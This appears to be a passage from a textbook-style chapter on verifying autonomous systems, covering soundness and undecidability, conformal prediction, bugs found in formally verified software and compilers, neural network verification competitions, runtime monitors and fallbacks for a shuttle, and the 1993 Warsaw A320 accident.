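One group at the workshop behind *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* tried a more systematic way to choose a verification method. It scored its case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as how open the environment is and how often things change. The group suggested scoring verification methods on the same scales, so that engineers could look for a method whose profile matches their system. It admits that its scores are subjective, and the scales leave out the cost of each method, which often determines the choice.

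The workshop report's other suggestion, which is probably more useful, is to verify each part of a system with whichever method suits it and connect the results through the parts' assumptions and guarantees. For the shuttle, engineers could use model checking for the doors and reachability analysis for the motion.

The connections need checking too. Suppose the detector team guarantees detection at 17 m, measured from the camera, while the braking team assumes 17 m measured from the front bumper. If the camera is 1.5 m behind the bumper, the shuttle will stop half a metre from the obstacle, although both teams' proofs are correct.

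### Why no tool can decide every case

A verification tool is *sound* if the property holds whenever the tool reports that it holds, and *complete* if the tool reports every case in which the property holds. The reachability tool that widened its ranges was sound but incomplete, because it would never report an unsafe shuttle as safe but could not confirm that a safe one was safe. Testing with an accurate oracle errs in the opposite direction, passing every correct program but also some faulty ones.

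Pezzè and Young warn that people use these terms inconsistently. If a tool looks for faults instead of confirming correctness, "sound" can mean that every fault it reports is real. Such a tool might still miss most faults, so a buyer should ask whether the tool can miss faults, report false ones, or both.

No automatic verification tool can be sound, complete and able to handle every program. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the *halting problem* of determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

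Suppose somebody wrote a perfect checker for whether a program would stop on a given input. Somebody could then write a program, D, that reads the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if the checker's answer is that D stops, and stops if the checker's answer is that D runs forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

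Pezzè and Young explain that the same difficulty affects almost every interesting property of a program's behaviour. For any program Q, we could design a shuttle that drives safely while Q runs in the background but steers into the nearest obstacle if Q stops. This shuttle obeys the 2 m rule exactly when Q runs forever, so a perfect checker for the rule would also solve the halting problem. Computer scientists call such properties *undecidable*.

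Pezzè and Young report that verification tools often fail in practice. Undecidability implies only that each tool must fail on at least one program, and nobody would build a shuttle that ran that program. Because a real computer has finite memory, an exhaustive search of its states would eventually end, but a single kilobyte can hold about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, which is far too many to search.

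Tool designers therefore have to give something up. Many give up precision and accept false alarms, as with the reachability tool. This works only when false alarms are few, because people looking for a real fault cannot cope with a long list of false reports.

Others give up generality by checking a simpler property that guarantees the one they want. Every variable in a program should have a value before the program uses it, but no tool can determine this in every case. Java instead requires a value on every path through the program's text, including paths the program can never take, so it rejects some programs that would have worked. For the shuttle, engineers could replace the 2 m rule with "brake fully whenever an obstacle is within 20 m". This rule would be much easier to check, but it would rule out a good shuttle that slows down gently.

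Theorem proving is precise and general but not automatic. People have to supply the ideas for the proof, and they may never find them.

### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The guarantees described so far are logical, and allow no exceptions within their assumptions. Systems with learned components are often too complex for such proofs, so some researchers aim for a probability instead. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend a statistical method that turns a set of past results into a limit on the next one. The method, *conformal prediction*, works as follows:

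1. Carry out K runs and give each a score, with higher scores for worse runs.
2. Choose δ, the acceptable probability that the next run's score will exceed the limit.
3. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next run's score will be no higher than this with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose engineers make 99 stops with the shuttle and choose δ = 0.05. They can score each stop by its robustness with the sign reversed, so that higher means worse. The position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, and the 95th-lowest score belongs to the stop with the fifth-lowest robustness. If that stop had 0.4 m to spare, the next stop will have at least 0.4 m to spare with at least 95% probability.

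This works because the new stop is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, from worst to best. It ranks below the fifth-worst of the earlier stops only if it takes one of the bottom five places, which has a probability of 5%. Engineers don't need to know how the shuttle's software works or how the scores are distributed.

They do need the old and new runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the results was equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but ninety-nine stops in July followed by one in January are not, because the conditions differ.

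The 95% is also an average over all the series of 99 stops that the engineers might have made. An unlucky series gives a limit that is too optimistic, and the engineers cannot tell from the results whether theirs was unlucky. The 3/n rule measures something different from the conformal calculation. After 99 clean stops, the rule gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3%, while the conformal calculation gives a 1% probability that the next stop will be worse than all 99.

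Conformal prediction still needs a very large number of runs to show that failures are very rare. With too few runs, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list and the method gives no limit. The minimum is 19 runs at δ = 0.05, but nearly a billion at the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹. A 95% guarantee is also weak for brakes. If the shuttle makes 200 stops a day, about ten of them could fall below the limit.

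Lindemann and colleagues classify this method as formal verification but distinguish it from exhaustive methods such as model checking. When a learned system is described as "formally verified", readers should therefore check whether the guarantee covers every case or allows a failure probability δ.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Every proof about software relies on things that nobody has proved, usually including the specification, the verification tool, the operating system and the hardware. Engineers call these the *trusted computing base*. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) investigated whether that trust was justified in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers and follows a *protocol*, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent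 when machines crash or messages get lost.

The researchers read the code and ran the servers while their tools duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | a check that could never fail, because it repeated a condition the program had just tested |
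| Verification tools | 3 | a verifier that reported success when the user interrupted it |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | a server that crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Its program ensured that each request took effect exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, so users could not rely on the proof to guarantee exactly-once behavior. In a payment system, a fault like that could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood the property they set out to prove, it did not include this requirement.

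Two of the tool bugs together caused the verification process to approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The IronFleet package included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The program that managed the process stopped reading the output at a line reporting no errors and missed a later line reporting the crash.

Proof tools still have bugs of this kind. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short bogus proof of the theorem that Lean marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine formal proof of the same theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much, so confidence in such a proof depends heavily on the checker. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution.

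One bug appeared in code that a tool had generated from a proved program. A Verdi server ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to track unfinished function calls, while preparing an update for another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof had not modelled memory use. In real service, the lagging server might have caused all the others to crash in turn.

The zero protocol bugs in the last row is the most important result, because protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, with at least one in every system. They caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems had many more features and users.

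Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to make ordinary code fail, but proved code can violate its proved property only if a fault in the specification or the verifier also hides the mistake.

### Testing a verified compiler

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems, but an earlier study of a very different program had a similar result. A *compiler* translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, so a faulty one can undermine a proof about the code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel and of Airbus's flight-control software as examples of this risk.

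CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave exactly as the original program requires. Any safety property that engineers prove about the original program therefore also holds for the compiled one.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. This comparison served as a test oracle, so they did not have to work out the right answer for any program. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

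Six bugs found in the CompCert compiler made it produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, an early stage of translation that the proof did not then cover. One made the compiler treat −1 as greater than 1. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. These two did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers.

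Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, about six years of processor time testing with Csmith had found no wrong code from the development version. The researchers also found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, though they had found bugs there in every other compiler they tested.

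Csmith's programs contained no strings, recursion or decimal arithmetic, so the tests provide no evidence about how CompCert handles them. CompCert can also still produce wrong code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where errors could enter, from the models of the source and target languages to the ways CompCert calls algorithms outside the proof.

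### Testing what the proof leaves out

These two studies largely support the view that proofs work, although people sometimes cite bugs in verified software as evidence that they don't. The proved parts behaved as proved, apart from running out of memory, which no proof had covered. The bugs were concentrated where proved code met something unproved.

The lean-zip library is a later example. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* reports that 105 million runs on automatically generated inputs exposed one bug in Lean's runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run, and another in an unverified part of the library. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the runtime bug as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Such errors are often a security risk, so a bug outside the code covered by a proof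 can be as serious as one inside it.

A proof should therefore change what engineers test. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that skip the proved components and target the specification, the verifier and the connecting code. The tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Some tests are very simple, such as giving the verifier a false statement and checking that it reports an error. Another tool disables random pieces of a correct program and checks whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably omits something that the program does.

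Tests can also improve the proof. In one of the workshop's case studies, the robot BERT 2 helps a person assemble a table and must check the person's gaze, hand position and grip before letting go of a table leg. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation and experiments with the physical robot, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others.

Engineers would make better use of track time by measuring the figures that the shuttle's proof assumes (top speed, reaction time, detection distance and braking) than by repeating stops to confirm the algebra. They still need some complete runs, because their list of assumptions may have gaps, as it did for pedestrians who walk. They should also try to make the proof fail. If they set the braking in the model to 3 m/s², the shuttle needs 21.7 m to stop and hits an obstacle 20 m away. If the tool still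 reports that the rule holds, the model, the formula or the tool has an error.

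## Verifying systems that contain neural networks

The proof of the shuttle's 2 m rule assumes that the shuttle detects every obstacle at 20 m, and its detector is a neural network. To prove that assumption, engineers would have to reason about the network, and many of the methods they use on ordinary software don't work on neural networks.

Engineers can verify hand-written code by reading it, working out what each part does, and proving properties of the parts that together imply a property of the whole. In a trained network, usually no single number represents a recognizable object such as a leg or a wheel, so engineers have no readable design to check the network against.

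Testers can't try every input to a neural network, even if they only consider slight variations of one small picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one brightness level, go down one or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² versions, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

Nobody has a formula for what counts as a pedestrian, so researchers often settle for checking a property called *local robustness*. They take a picture that the network labels correctly and choose a small limit, ε. The network is locally robust at that picture if it gives the same label to every picture whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε.

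This property is precise, but a detector needs to do far more than satisfy it. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust. The property also covers only tiny neighbourhoods around images that somebody has already labelled. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems in which a robot's camera moves slightly. One of the movements is a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the shuttle travels in a millionth of a second.

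Engineers can write better properties when a network's inputs are physical quantities. One network in the same competition estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Its makers can require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading changes and to stay within an expected range for given readings.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Here is a complete neural network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1:

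h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The units h₁ and h₂ are *neurons*. Each computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU). A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

The quickest method is to work out a range for each quantity in turn. Both sums lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but doesn't settle the question, because 2 is more than 1.5. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although h₁ can reach 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ only when x₂ is 1.

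Splitting the problem by which neurons are on gives four cases, and in each one y is a simple formula.

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The proof applies only to inputs within the range. The input (2, 0), which is outside it, gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so y = 3, twice the limit. Such an error could easily occur if a sensor reported feet to a network designed for metres.

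### From Reluplex to branch and bound

The number of cases to verify in a neural network can double with each neuron, so a network of 300 neurons can have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues faced this problem with Reluplex, a verification tool they presented in 2017. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which used 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and gives a score to each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

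Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. At first it treats each neuron's sum and output as separate unknowns that need not satisfy the ReLU rule. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when corrections keep failing. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

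Most of the best tools now begin by calculating bounds, but better ones than the ranges above. When a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Substituting that line for both neurons of the small network gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the property follows without splitting. This method is called *bound propagation*, and graphics processors can run it very quickly on large networks.

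It wouldn't prove y ≤ 1.2, which is also true. A tool can prove this by *branch and bound*, splitting one neuron, recalculating the bounds, and splitting again only where they are still too loose. With h₁ off, y equals h₂, which is at most 1, so that case is proved. With h₁ on, the bound is still 1.5, so the tool splits h₂ as well and finds that y is at most 1 in both cases. It examines three cases instead of four. On a network with hundreds of neurons, skipping cases this way can let a tool finish a proof in seconds that it otherwise couldn't complete.

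Smaller input ranges also make properties easier to prove. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1, and x₂ between 0 and 0.1, then h₁ is always on and the tool never has to split it. Even the crude ranges then give y ≤ 1.1. Robustness to very small changes is similarly easier to prove because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout the range. Relusplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that more of its neurons can switch but its outputs stay exactly the same.

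No verification method is likely to be fast on every network. For the competition, Manino turned 100 logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer, so that deciding whether the network has a certain property solves the puzzle. No one knows a fast general method for this class of puzzles.

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has made large progress. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 of the competition's questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and the overall winner often needed only about two seconds. The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found inputs that violate it in the other 47.

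### What the tools could settle in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and the organizers ran them on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool could report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or stop without a result.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding system Claude Code.

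The 94% depends a good deal on which questions people submitted. Nearly a third were about sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the winner settled all of them.

| Network | Parameters | Questions α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
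| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

For the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer problems, the designers removed cases that a simple method could already prove, so these success rates do not represent typical pictures. The VGG-16 problems may have been easier than the network's size suggests, since some of them changed only a single pixel.

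The traffic-sign row is the most relevant to the shuttle. All 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any sign robust, even against changes of one brightness level. The networks were unusual, with weights restricted mostly to +1 and −1, so the result may not extend to other sign readers.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Kaulen supplied six image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A comparable network classified 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5% for changes of up to 8 levels. A shuttle maker who wanted the wider guarantee would have to accept a detector that is wrong much more often on ordinary pictures.

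Someone with a new network may also do worse than the competitors, who know the benchmarks and tune their tools to them. In the 2025 contest, participants chose their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entry that gives an idea of what a non-expert might achieve, settled 1,551 questions, or 46%.

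### Wrong answers from verification tools

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers classed as incorrect or missing its counterexample. A tool called Agate gave 955 such answers, most of which seem to come from one late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, and the winner gave one. A wrong answer lost 150 points and a right one earned 10, so the teams had a strong incentive to avoid errors.

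The scoring can miss mistakes because it counts an answer of "holds" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT answered "holds" to all 200 questions, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, could prove only 123. No other tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. All 200 answers may be right, but I'd put much less weight on them than on α,β-CROWN's 123, because the designers had already removed most pictures with known counterexamples and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

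One remedy is to include questions with known answers. The logic puzzles do this, as does SoundnessBench, a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winner's one incorrect answer was to a SoundnessBench question. A better remedy, which the organizers describe as a longer-term goal, is to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until tools do this, a buyer should ask whether a second tool gave the same answer.

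### The distance to language models

VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The leading AI companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their current models.

The gap is wider than network size alone suggests. The vision transformers in the table have under a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet the winner failed on more than a third of the questions about them. They use *attention*, in which the network multiplies together quantities that depend on the input, and straight-line bounds on such products tend to be loose. Language models also use attention, but in many more layers than the competition's transformers, which had only two or three because the designers had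 shrunk them to make verification feasible.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to verify GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method checked whether the model's most likely next word, or piece of a word, would stay the same if the numbers representing the text changed slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it verified this for 20 of 50 samples.

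The method estimates how far the output can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, so its answers are not proofs. With a factor of 1.5, it approved 54% of the samples, but some of those approvals were false. A factor of 2 removed the known false approvals, which is good evidence that it works, but it may not always be enough.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show a more modest way to apply verification to language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses the list to classify the sentence, for instance as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The tools then checked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

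In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the classifier misclassifies some points. Some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, so the classifier could perform better in use than this suggests. In the other 418 boxes, the proof covers only the classifier, which is a small network, and not the language model that produces its inputs. If the language model converts a new rewording into numbers outside the box, the guarantee doesn't apply.

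### The loop around the network

Proving a property of each output of a network does not prove that the vehicle is safe, because each output affects how the vehicle moves and therefore what its sensors report next. Engineers call this cycle of sensor, controller and vehicle a *closed loop*.

A controller with a single neuron is enough to show the difference. Once a second it reads the distance to a parked van and sets the shuttle's speed:

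speed = max(0, 0.5 × (reading − 2))

A tool could immediately prove that the speed is zero whenever the reading is 2 m or less. This property sounds like the 2 m rule, but suppose the sensor can overestimate the distance by up to half a metre. If the shuttle starts 10 m from the van and the sensor makes the largest error each time, the shuttle behaves as follows.

| Time | True distance | Reading | Speed |
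|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.00 m | 10.50 m | 4.25 m/s |
| 1 s | 5.75 m | 6.25 m | 2.13 m/s |
| 2 s | 3.63 m | 4.13 m | 1.06 m/s |
| 3 s | 2.56 m | 3.06 m | 0.53 m/s |
| 4 s | 2.03 m | 2.53 m | 0.27 m/s |
| 5 s | 1.77 m | | |

After five seconds, the shuttle has broken the rule, even though the controller satisfied its proved property at every step. Changing the 2 in the formula to 2.5 fixes the fault, but only someone who analysed the sensor and the vehicle together would know to make that change.

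Reachability tools can analyze a control loop that contains a neural network by repeatedly passing the set of possible positions through the network and the equations of motion. Any overestimate of that set at one step carries into the next, so the set can become too large to prove anything over a long journey.

Engineers can also look for a function of the vehicle's state that decreases at every step, like energy in a system with friction. If they can prove that it decreases throughout a region, the vehicle cannot move from that region into dangerous states. The α,β-CROWN team submitted 80 questions of this kind about a small flying robot, and the two leading tools settled them all. To make verification possible, the team had replaced the robot's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them. The 68 positive answers therefore apply to the approximation, and extending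 them to the real robot requires a bound on the difference between the two.

Closed loops are much harder to verify when they include a camera, because the analysis has to account for what the camera will see from each position. Researchers attached a second network, which generates camera pictures, to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network takes only four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it. The answers cover every picture the generator can produce within the tested ranges, but real runways may have puddles or shadows that it never produces.

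*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project that combined several of these methods on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The researchers verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar. Because nobody can predict the currents accurately in advance, they also calculated reachable positions during the mission and ran monitors on board.

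### Rounding errors

Many verification methods assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round their calculations, so the network that runs is a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

A small network might compute h = max(0, x + 100,000,000) in a single neuron and then output y = h − 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every positive x, so it is easy to prove that y is at least 1 whenever x is. But in the common 32-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. With x = 3, the sum rounds to 100,000,000 and y is 0, which violates the proven property.

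A program that did the subtraction first would get the right answer. Two computers can therefore run the same network, add the same numbers in different orders, and produce different results on whether it satisfies a property. Few real networks contain numbers that differ this much in size, and the errors are usually tiny, but even a tiny error can invalidate a proof that leaves no margin.

The verification tool's own rounding can also lead it to approve a false property, for example if it calculates an upper bound of 1.5000001 and rounds it down to 1.5. A tool can avoid this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

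Rounding also forced the organizers to change their rules. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample, and both could be right. In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers ran each input through one fixed program, and if the output missed its limit by up to 0.0001, the tool got its points but the result didn't count against tools that had answered "holds". Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise, since the fixed program rounds too.

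Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a stricter limit than the one required. The output of the small network above never exceeds 1, which leaves ample room for rounding error if the required limit is 1.5 but none if it is exactly 1.

### A monitor and a fallback around the network

If engineers can't verify the network that drives the shuttle, they can instead verify a simple system that overrides it. A *runtime monitor* watches the shuttle as it drives, and a *fallback controller* takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The proof covers the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch to it, and holds whatever the network does before the switch.

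For the shuttle, the fallback could be full braking. Suppose the monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. It can let the network continue only if braking will still work at the next check. From 10 m/s, the shuttle needs 17 m to react, brake and stop 2 m short of an obstacle, and it can travel another 1 m before that check. The monitor must therefore trigger full braking whenever an obstacle is less than 18 m away. If the nearest obstacle is at least 18 m away, braking at the next check will still keep the shuttle 2 m clear, whatever the network does in between. The threshold can be shorter at lower speeds, but engineers have to allow for any speed the network might add before the brakes respond. At 5 m/s, with acceleration limited to 1 m/s², the threshold is about 8.3 m.

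This argument holds only if the shuttle starts in a state from which braking works, obstacles come into view at least 18 m away, and the network cannot override the switch. If a child runs out 5 m ahead, no fallback can prevent a collision.

The hardest condition is that the monitor's measurements, like a test oracle's, must be independent of the network's detections. A laser rangefinder can detect solid objects without recognising them, which makes its behaviour much easier to analyse. But it can't distinguish a child from a drifting carrier bag, so the shuttle will brake hard for both.

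The monitor's main drawback is false alarms. If it brakes needlessly once in 1,000 approaches and the shuttle makes 200 approaches a day, standing passengers face an unnecessary emergency stop every five days. Cautious assumptions also lower the shuttle's top speed. If the guarantee must hold on damp roads where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the top speed has to drop from 10 m/s to about 8.7 m/s for the shuttle to stop in time with 20 m of visibility.

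A monitor can reduce false alarms by estimating how likely a violation is. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane that is about to land while vehicles move near the runway. The monitor receives only noisy camera images of the vehicles. It has to estimate the probability that one will come too close, and raise an alarm if this probability exceeds a threshold.

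The method learns a model of the traffic from simulated runs. The model consists of a set of situations and the probabilities of moving from one to another, each given as a range because the simulations are limited. The monitor then uses the values in these ranges that produce the highest risk. For example, if the chance that a truck enters the runway lies between 10% and 30%, the monitor uses 30%. With a threshold of 25%, it raises an alarm, whereas a monitor that used the middle of the range would not.

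Skurka and colleagues prove that a monitor using ranges of probabilities never estimates a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same camera data, provided the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. They also show that the calculation stays manageable as the record of observations grows. In their experiments, monitors that used learned models were safer and more accurate than monitors trained without a model on the same amount of data.

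The guarantee depends on the simulations. If real drivers enter the runway more often than the model's ranges allow, the estimate may be too low. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong, since its only input comes from the cameras. The result also covers only the alarm, so engineers still have to prove that the plane can climb away safely from wherever it is when the alarm sounds.

For many systems, the fallback is the harder part. A drone with a low battery can't just stop, as a shuttle can. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the radio signal can fail. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. On the way, it could still hit a wall, a cable or a person, and in the worst case start a fire or an explosion. The engineers therefore did a separate hazard analysis, derived safety requirements,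 and tested the drone in a laboratory and in a simulated mine.

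## Validating the specification, the models and the system in use

Every proof, monitor and fallback described so far depends on measured figures and a rule written by people, and one of those figures could be badly wrong on the shuttle's first rainy day.

On a wet road the brakes might slow the shuttle at only 2.5 m/s², half the dry-road figure. From 10 m/s the shuttle still travels 5 m before the brakes respond, but braking now takes 10² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 20 m, so it needs 25 m to stop. It first detects an obstacle at 20 m, which leaves 15 m for braking. Over that distance its speed falls only to √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 15) = 5 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at 18 km/h.

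The proof of the 2 m rule is still valid, because it guaranteed a safe stop only for braking of at least 3.85 m/s². That assumption has failed, so rechecking the algebra or the code would not help. Someone has to compare the assumed braking figure with actual braking on the road.

That comparison validates the environment model. The makers also have to validate the specification against the need, and the finished system in its operating conditions. Success in one of these tasks doesn't carry over to the others. An accurate model of wet-road braking doesn't show whether 2 m is enough for a frightened pedestrian. Even if the distance is well chosen, the vehicle may fail to keep it on a wet road.

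### Flight 2904 and the meaning of "on the ground"

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft had been serviceable. Its braking logic, working as designed, delayed the braking.

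Besides wheel brakes, the aircraft had ground spoilers, which are wing panels that rise to reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either in the air can be disastrous, so they should work only on the ground. A computer can't directly detect whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers used substitute conditions. The reversers would deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers would deploy under the same condition, or when wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

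The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and flew 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind.

| Time | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | the right wheels touch down |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | the left leg compresses, which unlocks the spoilers and reversers |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | the spoilers are fully up |
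| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | the reversers reach full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | the aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

For nine seconds the aircraft travelled along the runway without spoilers or reversers. The extra speed, a precaution against windshear, delayed the condition for braking because the wings were still carrying much of the weight. The left landing gear leg compressed only after the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. An engineer who examined either the windshear rule or the braking rule alone could have found it reasonable.

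The aircraft used 755 m of runway in those nine seconds, and the investigators estimated that it needed about 310 m more than it had. Earlier braking still might not have saved it, because it was moving faster when it first touched down and water on the runway reduced its grip throughout.

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The Commission added that the braking logic limited the crew's options because they could not override it, and that the manual gave too little information about landing distances at higher speeds. It asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override. An override would also need validation, because a pilot might use it in the air by mistake.

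### Checking a specification against the need

Many specifications replace something people care about with something a machine can measure, as the A320's did. The shuttle's specification uses a 2 m gap as a measurable substitute for the safety of people in the street. The shuttle's makers could check this rule as follows.

1. For each measured quantity, write down what it stands for and look for situations where the two come apart, in both directions. The shuttle can keep 2 m from a cyclist and still scare her into the kerb. It can also pass 1 m from a hedge without harming anyone.
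2. Show people recorded or simulated runs instead of the text of the rule. Ask whether any run that passed was unacceptable, and whether any run that failed was fine.
3. Apply the rules together, in bad weather and with a part broken, since two sensible rules can interfere with each other.
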